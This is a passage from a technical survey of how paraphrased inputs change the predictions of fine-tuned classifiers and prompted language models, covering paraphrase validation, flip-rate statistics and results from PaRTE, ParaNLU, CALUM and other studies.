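One of the researchers then read every paraphrase alongside its original problem and rejected those that did not meet the definition. One problem is whether it is acceptable to cancel a job interview, given that "You are too lazy to get out of bed."

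| Paraphrase | Decision |
|---|---|
| "You lack the motivation to leave the comfort of your bed." | accepted |
| "You're feeling sick and can't make yourself rise from bed." | rejected |

Laziness makes cancelling less acceptable, while illness makes it more acceptable. A model that changed its answer on the second paraphrase would therefore be right, but in an unchecked dataset the change would have counted as an inconsistency.

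Three workers each writing three paraphrases of all 1,000 problems would produce 9,000. Only 7,782 (86%) remained after checking, so about one in seven was probably unusable, even though the writers could see the full problem. A study that skipped this check could mistake the effects of many bad paraphrases for inconsistency in the model.

To test the first reader's judgement, a second researcher and two outside annotators independently checked a sample of 100 paraphrases. The four readers largely agreed on which paraphrases to accept, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.81 (a measure similar to Cohen's kappa, but for more than two people). This score doesn't directly measure whether they would have given each accepted paraphrase the same label as the original.

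### Human and automatic paraphrases

Srikanth and colleagues also paraphrased the same 1,000 problems automatically, using GPT-3 and a specialised paraphrasing model. One of the researchers checked these paraphrases by hand too, and 7,295 passed. RoBERTa was more consistent on the automatic paraphrases than on the human ones in three of the four sources.

The automatic paraphrases were closer to the originals than the human ones were. They scored 24 to 31 for difference in vocabulary, depending on the source, compared with 34 to 40 for the human paraphrases, where a higher score means a greater difference. They also differed less in sentence structure, except in the source on social norms. Its problems have no background sentence, and the researchers suggest that this gave the human writers less context to draw on for complex rewordings.

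Studies that use only automatic paraphrases may therefore overestimate how consistently models answer human paraphrases. But the two sets of paraphrases differed in more than who wrote them. The people saw the whole problem, while the paraphrasing models were given only the sentence to be reworded. The human paraphrases were also less similar in meaning to the originals, so RoBERTa may sometimes have reacted to a new detail that the definition allowed. Newer language models can probably produce more varied paraphrases than the paraphrasing models tested here, especially if they are given the whole problem.

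### A pipeline of automatic checks

Faghih and colleagues wanted paraphrases of thousands of questions, too many to collect and check entirely by hand, so they used a language model to write them and discarded those that failed any of three automatic checks.

1. **Writing.** GPT-4.1-mini rewrites each question several times. Each time it receives a randomly chosen hint, such as to reorder the clauses or switch between active and passive voice, or it receives a tone, such as formal, casual or polite.
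2. **Word overlap.** A program counts the words that the two versions share and divides by the length of the shorter one. It discards the paraphrase if the result is 0.8 or more. "Which city is the capital of France?" shares five words with the six-word question "What is the capital of France?", so it scores 0.83 and fails. "Which city is the French capital?" shares three and passes with 0.5.
3. **Model judge.** GPT-4.1-mini reads both versions and answers yes or no to whether they ask the same thing, with the same assumptions and constraints.
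4. **Two-way entailment.** A model trained for natural language inference checks whether each version follows from the other. Both directions must score at least 0.75.

The last check tests whether each sentence implies the other, because a one-way test could pass a paraphrase that had lost a detail. For example, "She bought a red lamp" implies "She bought a lamp", but the second sentence does not imply the first.

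Srikanth and colleagues tried two-way entailment and found it too strict for their purposes. For example, it would exclude the coupon paraphrase, because a man who got a discount did not necessarily use a coupon. It can also be too lenient with questions. In the Vietnamese study, about 60% to 68% of the statements that answered a question instead of rewording it still passed. The entailment model treated one such statement, "When a person holds the monarchy, they are restricted in power", as equivalent to the question it came from. Faghih and colleagues' judge is better suited to catching this error, because it is instructed to check whether both versions ask the same thing. But the same model wrote and judged the paraphrases, so it might miss its own mistakes.

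The researchers therefore had five people check about 1,250 pairs. Their verdict matched the pipeline's on 98.0% of pairs from TruthfulQA and 96.9% from SimpleQA, which both test factual knowledge. It matched on 94.6% of pairs from MATH-500 and 92.4% from GSM8K, which contain mathematics problems. Agreement may have been lower for mathematics because a small change to a word problem can alter the calculation.

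They also repeated the GSM8K experiment with a second judge, keeping only paraphrases that both judges accepted. Adding GPT-5 reduced the average number of paraphrases per question from 8.4 to 7.3, while adding the smaller GPT-5.4-mini reduced it to 4.4. Two capable models can evidently disagree about a large share of paraphrases, so a judge's strictness matters as well as its ability.

### How much bad paraphrases could inflate a flip rate

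Suppose that 2% to 8% of a study's paraphrases have a different meaning from the original, roughly the range of disagreement in the human check. Let *q* be the share of bad paraphrases, *f* the flip rate on good ones and *g* the flip rate on bad ones. The measured flip rate is then

*F* = (1 − *q*)*f* + *qg*.

The bad paraphrases raise the measured rate above *f* by *q*(*g* − *f*), which is at most *q*. So if each item has one paraphrase, a bad share of 2% adds at most two percentage points, and a bad share of 8% adds at most eight.

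That can still account for much of a low flip rate. The mail filter in the earlier example flipped on 12% of messages. The table below gives its flip rate on good paraphrases under different assumptions.

| Share of bad paraphrases | True flip rate if every bad paraphrase causes a flip | True flip rate if half of them do |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10.2% | 11.2% |
| 8% | 4.3% | 8.7% |

In the worst case, two-thirds of the flips would come from bad paraphrases. A developer could find the actual share by rereading only the 120 pairs that flipped, because a bad paraphrase that leaves the prediction unchanged doesn't count as a flip.

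Bad paraphrases can distort scores much more when those scores use many paraphrases per item. If an item has eight paraphrases and each is bad independently with probability *q*, the chance that at least one is bad is 1 − (1 − *q*)⁸, which is 15% when *q* is 2% and 49% when *q* is 8%. A single bad paraphrase can make a model fail an item under strict accuracy or add a second label to the set, so the paraphrases used for these two scores need especially careful checking.

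The results on GSM8K suggest that bad paraphrases have a smaller effect. If they occurred independently and always changed the answer, even an otherwise perfect model would get some answers right and some wrong in about half the sets. GPT-4.1 did so in only 15%. The bad paraphrases must cluster around certain questions or often leave the answer unchanged, or the human annotators may have rejected some good ones.

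Comparing the original answer with the majority answer protects better against bad paraphrases, because one among eight can change the majority only if the vote was already close. Faghih and colleagues found that one model's original and majority answers differed on 23% of the questions from TruthfulQA. People disagreed with only 2% of the pipeline's verdicts for that dataset, so bad paraphrases are very unlikely to explain most of these differences.

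Doubtful paraphrases could matter more for accurate models, which have fewer real flips. On GSM8K, adding GPT-5 as a second judge reduced GPT-4.1-mini's mismatch with the majority from 2.7% to 1.4% of questions, while the weaker GPT-3.5's stayed at about 12.7%. Faghih and colleagues conclude that their findings don't depend on how strict the filter is, which is convincing for the weaker models. For the strongest ones, doubtful paraphrases may have caused up to half of the small mismatch, although a stricter judge might also remove good but difficult paraphrases.

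### Random variation between answers

Even when the paraphrase is good, a prompted model may change its answer by chance. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, then usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely options. Fine-tuned classifiers don't have this problem, since they return the label with the highest score.

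One way to remove deliberate randomness is to set the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely next token. Faghih and colleagues used fixed decoding of this kind. This does not remove the rounding errors that Kübler and colleagues described, and it means testing the model at a setting its users may not have chosen.

The other solution is to keep the randomness and run each wording several times. The baseline is how often the answer changes between runs of the same wording. Suppose a model labels a message "spam" in 90% of runs with the first wording and in 70% of runs with the second. Two runs of the first wording will disagree 18% of the time, and two runs of the second 42%, an average of 30%. A run of the first and a run of the second will disagree 34% of the time. Most of these disagreements would have happened without the paraphrase, but a researcher who saw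 only the 34% might attribute them all to it.

With two labels, the excess over the average baseline equals (*p* − *r*)², where *p* and *r* are the probabilities of "spam" under the two wordings. Here it is (0.9 − 0.7)², or four percentage points. Calculating it requires running each wording several times, because one may produce more random variation than the other.

*Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, a 2026 workshop paper by Maiti and Chowdhury, uses a baseline of this kind. They asked eight open models to sort 4,000 news excerpts into four categories, with the instructions worded four ways. They ran each wording three times at a low temperature of 0.2 and used the repeats of the original wording as the baseline.

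Hermes-3 did not keep the same label in all three repeats for 2.8% of the excerpts. In those cases at least two of the three pairs of runs disagree, so the baseline flip rate between two runs is about 1.9% to 2.8%. When the wording of the instructions changed, its labels did not match for 4.0% to 9.9% of excerpts, which is clearly more. For Falcon3, the baseline was about 4.1% to 6.2% and the rate for new wordings was 4.3% to 4.9%, so there is no clear sign that wording mattered. Both baselines are probably somewhat too high because they seem to include some replies with no readable label.

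With identical instructions, Olmo-3 gave the same readable label three times on only 34% of excerpts. Its labels matched between the original and reworded instructions on only 20% to 35%. A study without repeats could mistake that low agreement for extreme sensitivity to wording.

### Answers outside the requested format

Prompted models can also give an answer that the scoring program doesn't recognise. Suppose a model answers "billing" to one wording of an input and "This looks like a problem with the customer's bill" to another. A program that checks for the exact word "billing" marks the second reply as wrong and records a flip, although a person would judge the two answers to be the same.

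Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, tested five small language models at temperature zero on 150 queries and five rewritten versions of each. Some queries asked for only a label or the letter of an option, but rewriting them often led the models to reply in conversational prose. Only about 22% of the replies to rewritten versions of these queries contained the correct label anywhere as a whole word. Liu and Meng classify the other 78% as outside the set of permitted answers, but because that share covers every reply without the correct label, it may include some that gave a permitted but wrong one.

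The type of task predicted these failures better than the choice of model did. Whether a failure counts as inconsistency depends on the rewording. If the new version no longer clearly asks for a single word, the two inputs are not fully equivalent and a conversational reply is reasonable. If it still does, the model has failed to follow an instruction, but its answer to the question may not have changed.

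Maiti and Chowdhury measured the format of a reply separately from its answer. Their instructions required a reply in JSON, a text format with named fields that programs can read. Each reply had to contain the category, a short quotation from the news excerpt and a list of three key phrases. For an item about golf, Qwen2.5 correctly chose "Sports" under two wordings of the instructions, but one reply left out the brackets around the list, which made the JSON invalid.

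Qwen2.5's replies contained readable JSON 98.6% of the time under the original instructions, but only 31% of the time under two of the three paraphrases. Yet when the researchers searched the text of each reply for a category name, the labels matched those from the original instructions on about 95% of excerpts. A program that treated unreadable replies as a separate label would have reported a flip rate of roughly two-thirds instead of about 5%.

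Searching the whole reply solves this problem but can create another, because a reply such as "This is about business, not sports" contains two category names and a poorly written program might pick the wrong one. For open questions, Faghih and colleagues used four language models to grade each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and accepted a grade only if at least three agreed. For mathematics, they converted equivalent forms such as 0.25 and 1/4 to the same value before comparing them. They also applied the same grading rules to every paraphrase of a question, because inconsistent grading would make the model look inconsistent.

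## Evidence from fine-tuned text classifiers

When rewording a test set changes some of a classifier's predictions, accuracy can fall or stay about the same, depending on whether repaired items offset broken ones. The mail filter in the earlier example had 60 of each, so its accuracy stayed at 90%. With 110 broken items and 10 repaired ones, its flip rate would still have been 12%, but its accuracy would have dropped to 80%.

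A developer who measures accuracy on the reworded test set will notice if accuracy falls, but will miss changes that cancel out because as many predictions become correct as become wrong. Both patterns appear in studies of fine-tuned classifiers, and the flip rate, which is the share of predictions that change after rewording, doesn't show on its own which one occurred.

Most of these studies date from 2021 to 2024 and tested models such as BERT and RoBERTa. Developers still fine-tune models like these, but the figures are better read as a history of the problem than as a measurement of the newest systems.

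### Steady accuracy in PaRTE

*Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models* (Verma, Lal and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest example of changes that cancel out. Its test set, PaRTE, uses a two-label form of natural language inference, in which the model decides whether a second sentence (the hypothesis) probably follows from a first (the premise). In one pair, the premise is that security at the next G8 summit is expected to cost more than $150 million, and the hypothesis is that it will probably cost more than that amount.

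To build PaRTE, researchers used a paraphrasing model to rewrite the premises and hypotheses of 2,400 older test pairs, producing 14,400 sentences. They discarded those that shared too many words with the original. Crowd workers then rated how well each remaining paraphrase preserved the meaning, and marked ungrammatical ones. Finally, the researchers removed 52 examples (4%) in which paraphrasing might have changed the correct label. That left 1,126 examples, each consisting of an original pair and a version with a reworded premise, hypothesis or both. The crowd ratings and the final check both served to verify that the meaning survived, although *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) criticises PaRTE for having no such step.

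Verma and colleagues trained four classifiers on MNLI, a large inference dataset, and tested them on both versions. The two older designs were a bag-of-words model, which averages the words in each sentence and ignores their order, and a BiLSTM, which reads the words in sequence. The other two were the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa. The researchers also prompted GPT-3 for comparison. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the published percentages.

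| Model | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on paraphrases | Predictions changed | Broken | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 54.0% | 54.7% | 15.3% | 82 | 90 |
| BiLSTM | 51.6% | 51.2% | 16.7% | 96 | 92 |
| BERT | 72.1% | 72.6% | 9.5% | 51 | 56 |
| RoBERTa | 83.8% | 82.6% | 8.0% | 52 | 38 |
| GPT-3 (prompted) | 80.9% | 79.1% | 10.1% | 67 | 47 |

With only two labels, every changed prediction goes either from correct to incorrect or the reverse. RoBERTa changed 90 of its 1,126 predictions (8.0%) and ended up with 14 fewer correct predictions, so 52 became incorrect and 38 became correct.

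BERT changed 107 predictions when the inputs were paraphrased, yet its accuracy rose slightly. Even the largest drop in accuracy, GPT-3's 1.8 points, gives a McNemar statistic of 3.5, just below the usual significance threshold of 3.84. Verma and colleagues chose the share of changed predictions as their main measure because accuracy stays almost the same when a model loses and gains equal numbers of correct answers. They summarise this share as 8% to 16%, though it was 16.7% for the BiLSTM.

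These rates may understate how often the classifiers changed their predictions. MNLI has three labels, but the researchers merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into "not entailed" for the test, so a change from one of those two labels to the other would have counted as consistent.

The most accurate model, RoBERTa, also had the lowest flip rate, but much of that advantage comes from its accuracy. Two sets of predictions that are each about 83% accurate would differ in correctness on 28% of examples if their errors were unrelated, compared with 40% for two sets that are 72% accurate. Correcting for this with the kappa described earlier gives 0.76 for BERT, 0.71 for RoBERTa, 0.69 for the bag-of-words model, 0.68 for GPT-3 and 0.67 for the BiLSTM. By this measure, the five models are fairly close, and BERT is more consistent than RoBERTa.

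RoBERTa changed its prediction on 5.5% of the examples it had originally got right and 20.9% of those it had got wrong. It may well have been less certain about the second group, but accuracy also requires such a gap to stay steady when a model starts with far more right answers than wrong ones. RoBERTa started with 944 right and 182 wrong, so for corrections to equal new errors, the rate of change among the wrong answers would have had to be about five times the rate among the right ones.

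Rewording both sentences instead of one raised the flip rate by 3.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the model. An increase is plausible because more of the input changes, but only 122 examples had both sentences reworded, so RoBERTa's increase of 4.8 points amounts to about six examples.

### Accuracy and consistency in ParaNLU

PaRTE compares one original with one paraphrase at a time. Srikanth and colleagues collected several human paraphrases of each problem for ParaNLU, so they could also estimate how much of a model's success or failure depends on wording. In δ-SNLI, one of their four sources, the task is to decide whether a new fact makes a claim about a scene more or less likely. The table gives the results for that source, reweighted to resemble the ordinary test set. The last column applies the variance formula from the earlier section.

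| Model | Accuracy on the ordinary test set | Accuracy on paraphrases | P_C | Share of variance due to wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 55.7% | 52.6% | 80.9% | 38% |
| BiLSTM | 68.0% | 60.4% | 74.2% | 54% |
| RoBERTa | 86.7% | 84.6% | 90.1% | 38% |
| DeBERTa | 91.2% | 80.5% | 84.1% | 51% |
| GPT-3 Curie (prompted) | 48.9% | 51.3% | 88.0% | 24% |

For RoBERTa, the calculation runs as follows:

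- variance due to wording = (1 − P_C)/2 = (1 − 0.901)/2 = 0.0495
- total variance = A(1 − A) = 0.846 × 0.154 = 0.1303
- share due to wording = 0.0495/0.1303 = 38%

Excluding comparisons of a paraphrase with itself raises the share to roughly 43%. So a good part of the variation in RoBERTa's correctness across problems reflects how the author phrased each problem, and the rest reflects how hard the problems are for the model.

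RoBERTa has a much higher P_C than the bag-of-words model, but wording accounts for 38% of the variance in both. The bag-of-words model has a lower P_C because it is close to guessing, which makes its total variance larger.

A model can also have a high P_C when its accuracy is barely better than chance. On α-NLI, another of the four sources, the bag-of-words model had a P_C of 100% and an accuracy of 52.4%, and the BiLSTM had a P_C of 100% and an accuracy of 51.6%. The task is to choose between two possible middle sentences for a short story, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%. A model that always chose the first sentence would produce results like these, because it would be right on every wording of about half the problems and wrong on every wording of the others.

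When rewording a problem changed whether RoBERTa answered it correctly, the gains and losses mostly cancelled out in its overall accuracy. On δ-SNLI, its accuracy was 2.1 points lower on paraphrases than on the ordinary test set, a difference that could easily arise by chance with 250 problems. Yet given two paraphrases of the same problem, it got one right and the other wrong 9.9% of the time. Accuracy fell on all four sources, by 2.0 to 4.7 points, so the paraphrases were probably a little harder, but not by enough to explain most of the changes.

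The unweighted figures for this comparison are misleading. On the 250 δ-SNLI problems chosen for ParaNLU, RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 51.2% on the original wordings to 53.8% on the paraphrases. Because the sample contained so many problems that were hard for RoBERTa, there were many wrong answers that a new wording could correct and relatively few right answers that it could make wrong.

DeBERTa was the most accurate model on all four ordinary test sets, but its accuracy fell on the paraphrases in every source. On the same selected problems, rewording lowered its accuracy from 76.8% to 70.4% in δ-SNLI and from 85.6% to 73.5% in α-NLI. The researchers had selected the problems by RoBERTa's confidence, not DeBERTa's, so the selection effect distorts this comparison less. A developer who chose DeBERTa over RoBERTa on test accuracy alone would have picked the less consistent model in three of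 the four sources.

### Swapped sentences and changed punctuation in CALUM

The largest effects come from a CALUM test that doesn't reword anything. Jang and colleagues used this framework to swap the premise and hypothesis along with their tags. In a separate test, they kept the order and replaced the colon in each tag with square brackets. Neither change affects what the sentences mean or which one is the premise.

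The researchers call the result a lower bound on consistency, meaning that a model should pass this test before anyone tries it on real paraphrases. RoBERTa-large kept 98.9% of its MNLI predictions when only the punctuation changed and 64.3% after the swap. The human annotators agreed with themselves 96.0% of the time in both tests.

CALUM reports no accuracy for the swapped pairs, but RoBERTa-large's other results set bounds on it. The model's original accuracy was 90.0%, and it kept its prediction on 64.3% of pairs after the swap. At best, all the kept predictions were right and the model corrected all its original errors, which made up 10.0% of the pairs. Its accuracy after the swap was therefore at most 64.3% + 10.0% = 74.3%, a drop of at least 15.7 points. At worst, the 35.7% of predictions that changed had all been right, which would leave an accuracy of 90.0% − 35.7% = 54.3%.

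So reordering lowers accuracy here as well as causing flips. The same calculation gives less definite results for RoBERTa-large on CALUM's other English tasks. The calculation assumes that the accuracy and agreement figures describe the same or similar pairs.

| Task | Accuracy | Agreement after swap | Agreement after punctuation change | Possible accuracy after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (inference) | 90.0% | 64.3% | 98.9% | 54.3% to 74.3% |
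| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 94.1% | 81.8% | 99.0% | 75.9% to 87.7% |
| RTE (inference) | 74.7% | 59.6% | 90.0% | 34.3% to 84.9% |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 91.2% | 96.7% | 99.3% | 87.9% to 94.5% |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 84.4% | 93.9% | 96.4% | 78.3% to 90.5% |

Accuracy must have fallen on MNLI and QNLI. On RTE it could have fallen, risen or stayed the same, even though the model changed about 40% of its predictions. On the last two tasks, so few predictions changed that accuracy can't have changed much.

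Korean models gave similar results. KoBERT was 85.6% accurate on a Korean inference dataset, but only 55.2% of its predictions stayed the same after the swap, so its accuracy on the swapped pairs was at most 69.6%.

Jang and colleagues suggest that models do better on QQP and MRPC because learning whether two sentences mean the same thing teaches a model to look past the wording. Another, simpler explanation is that having the same meaning is symmetric, so a model can ignore the tags and still give the same answer after a swap. Inference is not symmetric, because one sentence can imply another without being implied by it.

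A classifier that treated whichever sentence came first as the premise would therefore evaluate the pair in the reverse direction after the swap. It would usually keep its prediction for contradictions, which hold in both directions, and for many neutral pairs, but change "entailment" to "neutral". Since MNLI has roughly equal numbers of the three labels, such a classifier would keep about two-thirds of its predictions, which is close to RoBERTa-large's 64.3%. This doesn't prove that the model relied on position, but counting the flips separately for each label would be an easy way to check.

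### Formats absent from training

The 35.7% flip rate from the swap is much too high as an estimate of how often a deployed classifier would contradict itself. During training, the premise always came first and always had the tag "Premise:", so a model could learn to use either the position or the tag and give the same answer on every training example. A developer can also keep the order fixed in the program that feeds the classifier, so users might never encounter the problem.

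Swapping the order of the premise and hypothesis gives better evidence of what the model learned than paraphrasing them does. A person who reads "Hypothesis:" before "Premise:" knows which sentence is which, without having practised on that order. RoBERTa-large's 90.0% accuracy on the original format couldn't reveal that it didn't use these tags reliably. Real paraphrases are a fairer test of everyday reliability, because a developer can control the order of two fields but not how customers phrase their complaints.

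The punctuation change is harder to dismiss, because most models handled it well without training on brackets. In one failure, RoBERTa-large predicted that "Microsoft was established in Italy in 1985" implied "Microsoft was established in 1985" when the tags had colons, but not when they had brackets.

T5, a model that writes its label as text instead of choosing from a fixed list, did far worse. After the punctuation change, T5-base gave the same answer as before on 6.4% of MNLI pairs, 0.1% of QNLI pairs and none of the RTE or MRPC pairs. T5-large gave the same answer on 83.2% of MNLI pairs, but also on none of the RTE or MRPC pairs. Jang and colleagues used versions of T5 that others had already fine-tuned on inputs with colons. When given brackets instead, these models often didn't produce a label at all. In one case, T5-large wrote fragments of the input instead of "equivalent" or "not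 equivalent".

The near-zero scores therefore measure a failure to answer in the required form and don't show that T5 changed its judgement about the sentences. On the swap, which kept the colons, T5-large was the most consistent model on all three inference tasks, with 85.7% agreement on MNLI. Averaging its two scores would hide that they measure different failures.

CALUM also shows that a more accurate model can be less consistent. On RTE, which has only about 2,500 training pairs, the larger version of GPT-2 was more accurate than the base version (70.4% against 61.0%) but kept far fewer of its predictions after the swap (40.1% against 62.5%). The larger versions of RoBERTa and Electra were also more accurate but less consistent. The researchers suspect that large models overfit small training sets, learning details of the examples that don't carry over to new inputs. The small Electra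 model was only 55.4% accurate on RTE, little better than guessing, so part of the explanation may be that a weak model looks consistent when it favors one label regardless of the input.

### Entailment models tested on five rewordings

How a study selects its items can also make the two patterns impossible to tell apart. In *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024) tested six models fine-tuned on MNLI, including BART, RoBERTa and three sizes of DeBERTa. They kept only the items that a model had answered correctly, had another language model write five paraphrases of each hypothesis, and counted an item as a failure if at least one paraphrase changed the predicted label.

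The average failure rate was 12.9% on MNLI and 23.7% on two other inference datasets, SNLI and ANLI. The researchers call these figures losses of performance, but the tests included only items answered correctly before paraphrasing, so the measured accuracy could not rise. Accuracy on the complete dataset might have fallen, or paraphrasing might have corrected enough other answers to offset the losses.

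Counting an item as failed if any of its five paraphrases fails also produces a higher rate than PaRTE's comparison of single pairs. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a question with four paraphrases, one of which changes the answer. The first method counts the question as 100% flipped, and the second counts it as 25%. Given Arakelyan and colleagues' 12.9%, a single random paraphrase could have broken anywhere from 2.6% of correct answers, if only one paraphrase failed for each failed item, to 12.9%, if all five failed together. In PaRTE, one paraphrase broke 5.5% of RoBERTa's correct answers, which is within that range.

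RoBERTa-large answered 90.6% of the original MNLI items correctly, but it failed on at least one paraphrase for 11.6% of those. Its estimated strict accuracy, meaning the share of items it answered correctly in all six wordings, is therefore 0.906 × 0.884, or about 80%. That is roughly 10 percentage points below its accuracy on the original wording.

The researchers used the model under test to check that each paraphrase and its original sentence entailed each other. The model had therefore in effect classified the two sentences as equivalent, yet it gave them different labels when each was paired with the premise. A failure to recognise the paraphrase can't explain these results. Two human annotators also judged 100 of the pairs and marked 99% as equivalent, so bad paraphrases probably caused few of the failures.

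Arakelyan and colleagues overstate the severity of the changes when they say that about half went to the opposite label, such as from "entailment" to "contradiction". They counted every change away from "neutral" as an opposite one, although "neutral" has no opposite. Among MNLI items with the correct label "entailment", 13.4% failed, but only 2.8% moved to "contradiction". Among those with the correct label "contradiction", 11.2% failed and 3.7% moved to "entailment". Most changes from these two labels were to "neutral", which is a smaller error.

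The higher failure rate outside MNLI also requires careful interpretation. On SNLI, where the models were 84% to 89% accurate, the average failure rate was 16.5%. On the three parts of ANLI, it was 41% to 49%, but accuracy there was only 27% to 53%, and guessing among three labels would give 33%. Some of the correct answers were presumably lucky guesses, and there is little reason to expect those to stay the same when the input is reworded.

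On the familiar data, DistilBART, a compressed version of BART, was almost as accurate as BART-large but noticeably less consistent. Its accuracy on MNLI was 87.2%, against 90.1% for BART-large, and its failure rate was 16.8%, against 12.4%. Increasing DeBERTa's size, however, lowered its failure rate only from 13.8% to 11.5%.

### Simplified news and web texts

The main evidence for classifiers that judge a text's topic or tone comes from Anschütz and colleagues, who compared predictions for original sentences with those for simplified versions. They tested ten ready-made classifiers in English, German and Italian, plus GPT-3.5, on tasks that included classifying topic, sentiment and emotion, and detecting fake news in English and toxic comments in German. On average, the classifiers changed about 20% of their predictions when the sentences were simplified. The rate reached 50% on Newsela,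 a collection of English news sentences that experts had simplified to four levels.

These results cannot be assigned to either pattern, because the researchers had no correct labels for the sentences. The English topic classifier was 94% accurate on its own benchmark, and simplification changed more than 30% of its predictions. If it had also been 94% accurate on the original Newsela sentences, its accuracy on the simplified ones could have been at most 76%, a clear drop. But it may have been much less accurate on isolated news sentences than on its benchmark, in which case newly correct predictions could have offset many of the new errors.

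Many of the English sentiment classifier's flips were between similar labels, but few of the emotion classifier's were. The sentiment classifier chose from five ratings, and its flip rate dropped by more than 20 percentage points when the researchers ignored moves to a neighboring rating. Grouping the negative emotions into a single category reduced the emotion classifier's flip rate by only about five points.

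Differences between languages are harder to interpret. The Italian topic classifier had ten labels and an accuracy of 57%, yet it changed only about 10% of its predictions. Anschütz and colleagues take this as a sign that the number of labels and the quality of the classifier matter little. But the Italian texts and the ways they were simplified also differed from those in the other languages, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the classifier from the effect of the texts. Earlier research had also found factual errors in English simplification datasets, which could have changed some of the correct labels.

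The Italian data were more useful for comparing types of edit, because annotators had recorded what each simplification did. Replacing or deleting individual words changed at least as many predictions as splitting a sentence or changing its grammar. In the English texts, replacing the names of people, places and organisations with the word "NAME" made the emotion and fake-news classifiers more consistent but the topic classifier less consistent, probably because names help to identify a topic.

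### Classifier studies from 2026

Recent work on fine-tuned classifiers has moved towards correcting inconsistent predictions on paraphrases. *Constrained Paraphrase Consistency for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), for example, trains a DeBERTa classifier to give similar predictions for a text and a paraphrase made by translating the text into another language and back.

A classifier might change its label even when the text stays the same, because rounding errors can vary with the other texts in a batch. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) tests this in 180 small classifiers by changing the order of the texts, the other texts in the batch and the amount of padding (blank filler that makes short texts as long as longer ones). The classifiers started from random weights instead of pretrained ones, so the results may not carry over to a fine-tuned BERT. Still, a researcher who measures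 a very low flip rate, such as the 1.1% that followed CALUM's punctuation change on MNLI, should first check how many labels change without any edit.

The difficulty with Arakelyan's figures also arises in studies that combine text with images. In *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026), a model that answers questions about chest X-rays had an accuracy of 78.7% but changed 74% of its predictions when the questions were reworded. If the 74% describes single pairs of wordings, accuracy on the rewordings was at most 47.3%, which would be an extreme fall. If it counts every question with at least one changed answer, accuracy might hardly have changed. Targeted fine-tuning cut the rate to 13%. Only 10 of the 114 remaining flips came from rewordings that altered the clinical meaning, so bad paraphrases are not the main explanation for them.

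*GUI-Perturbed* (2026) tested two kinds of change in one experiment, using models that locate items on a computer screen from written instructions. Changing the screen's visual style altered 698 of 4,680 results (14.9%), 378 for the worse and 320 for the better, so accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. The study treats that drop as indistinguishable from zero, although McNemar's statistic for those counts is 4.8, slightly above the usual threshold for significance. The other kind of change altered a similar number of results, 726, but mostly for the worse.

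## Evidence from prompted large language models

Most recent experiments on prompted models use question answering instead of classification. Researchers grade each answer, for instance as "correct" or "incorrect", and compare the grades across wordings of the same question, as they would compare a classifier's labels.

Faghih and colleagues ran the most detailed of these experiments. They tested 13 models: four from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini), two Llama models, Qwen-2.5 7B, and six Qwen-3 models of different sizes. They randomly sampled questions from four tests: 1,129 from SimpleQA (short factual questions), 511 from TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions), 989 from GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) and 152 from MATH-500 (harder mathematics). Each model answered every question in its original wording and in several checked paraphrases, with fixed decoding.

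### Changes in average accuracy

Average accuracy across all wordings was mostly within five percentage points of accuracy on the original wording. The largest difference was 7.3 points, for Qwen-3 1.7B on MATH-500. Yet up to 47% of paraphrase sets contained more than one label.

Accuracy stayed steady partly because it was already low for most models. Nine of the 13 models answered 5% or less of the SimpleQA questions correctly, and a model that starts at 1% can't drop by more than one percentage point. A model with low accuracy can also be highly consistent. Llama-3.1 8B declined to answer 95.9% of the SimpleQA questions, and its original and majority labels differed on only 2.6%.

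On GSM8K, all 13 models were less accurate on average across the wordings than on the original, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. A loss in every model suggests that the paraphrases were harder or worse than the originals, or that the models had seen the originals in training. GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen-3 0.6B lost almost the same amount (4.3 and 4.4 points), although one started at 94.0% and the other at 62.7%, which points to a cause in the paraphrases themselves. Human readers had disagreed with the automatic checks on 7.6% of GSM8K pairs, so faulty paraphrases could explain much of the loss.

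On TruthfulQA, where people disagreed with only 2% of the verdicts, average accuracy rose for five models and fell for eight. This split is closer to what we would expect if the wordings were equally difficult.

### Broken and repaired answers

The published percentages are precise enough to calculate how many correct answers each model lost and gained. The table compares the original answer with the majority answer for one model on each test, and includes two cases where accuracy did not change.

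| Model and test | Questions scored | Right in the original wording | Broken | Repaired | Right by majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 1.7B on TruthfulQA | 385 | 65 (16.9%) | 22 | 22 | 65 (16.9%) |
| GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA | 1,040 | 398 (38.3%) | 45 | 46 | 399 (38.4%) |
| GPT-4.1 on GSM8K | 970 | 912 (94.0%) | 17 | 13 | 908 (93.6%) |
| GPT-4o on MATH-500 | 144 | 114 (79.2%) | 7 | 7 | 114 (79.2%) |

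Qwen-3 1.7B had the highest mismatch rate in the study on TruthfulQA, 23.12% (89 of 385 questions). The 22 broken and 22 repaired questions account for 44 of these, and their effects on accuracy cancelled out. The other 45 moved between "incorrect" and "not attempted", which both score zero, so they could not have affected accuracy.

When Faghih and colleagues took the majority answer from GPT-3.5 on SimpleQA, accuracy fell from 9.1% to 6.8%, and the share of questions not attempted rose from 54.4% to 66.6%. The rise in unattempted questions matters to users even though accuracy changed little, because a model that declines to answer is less misleading than one that gives a false answer.

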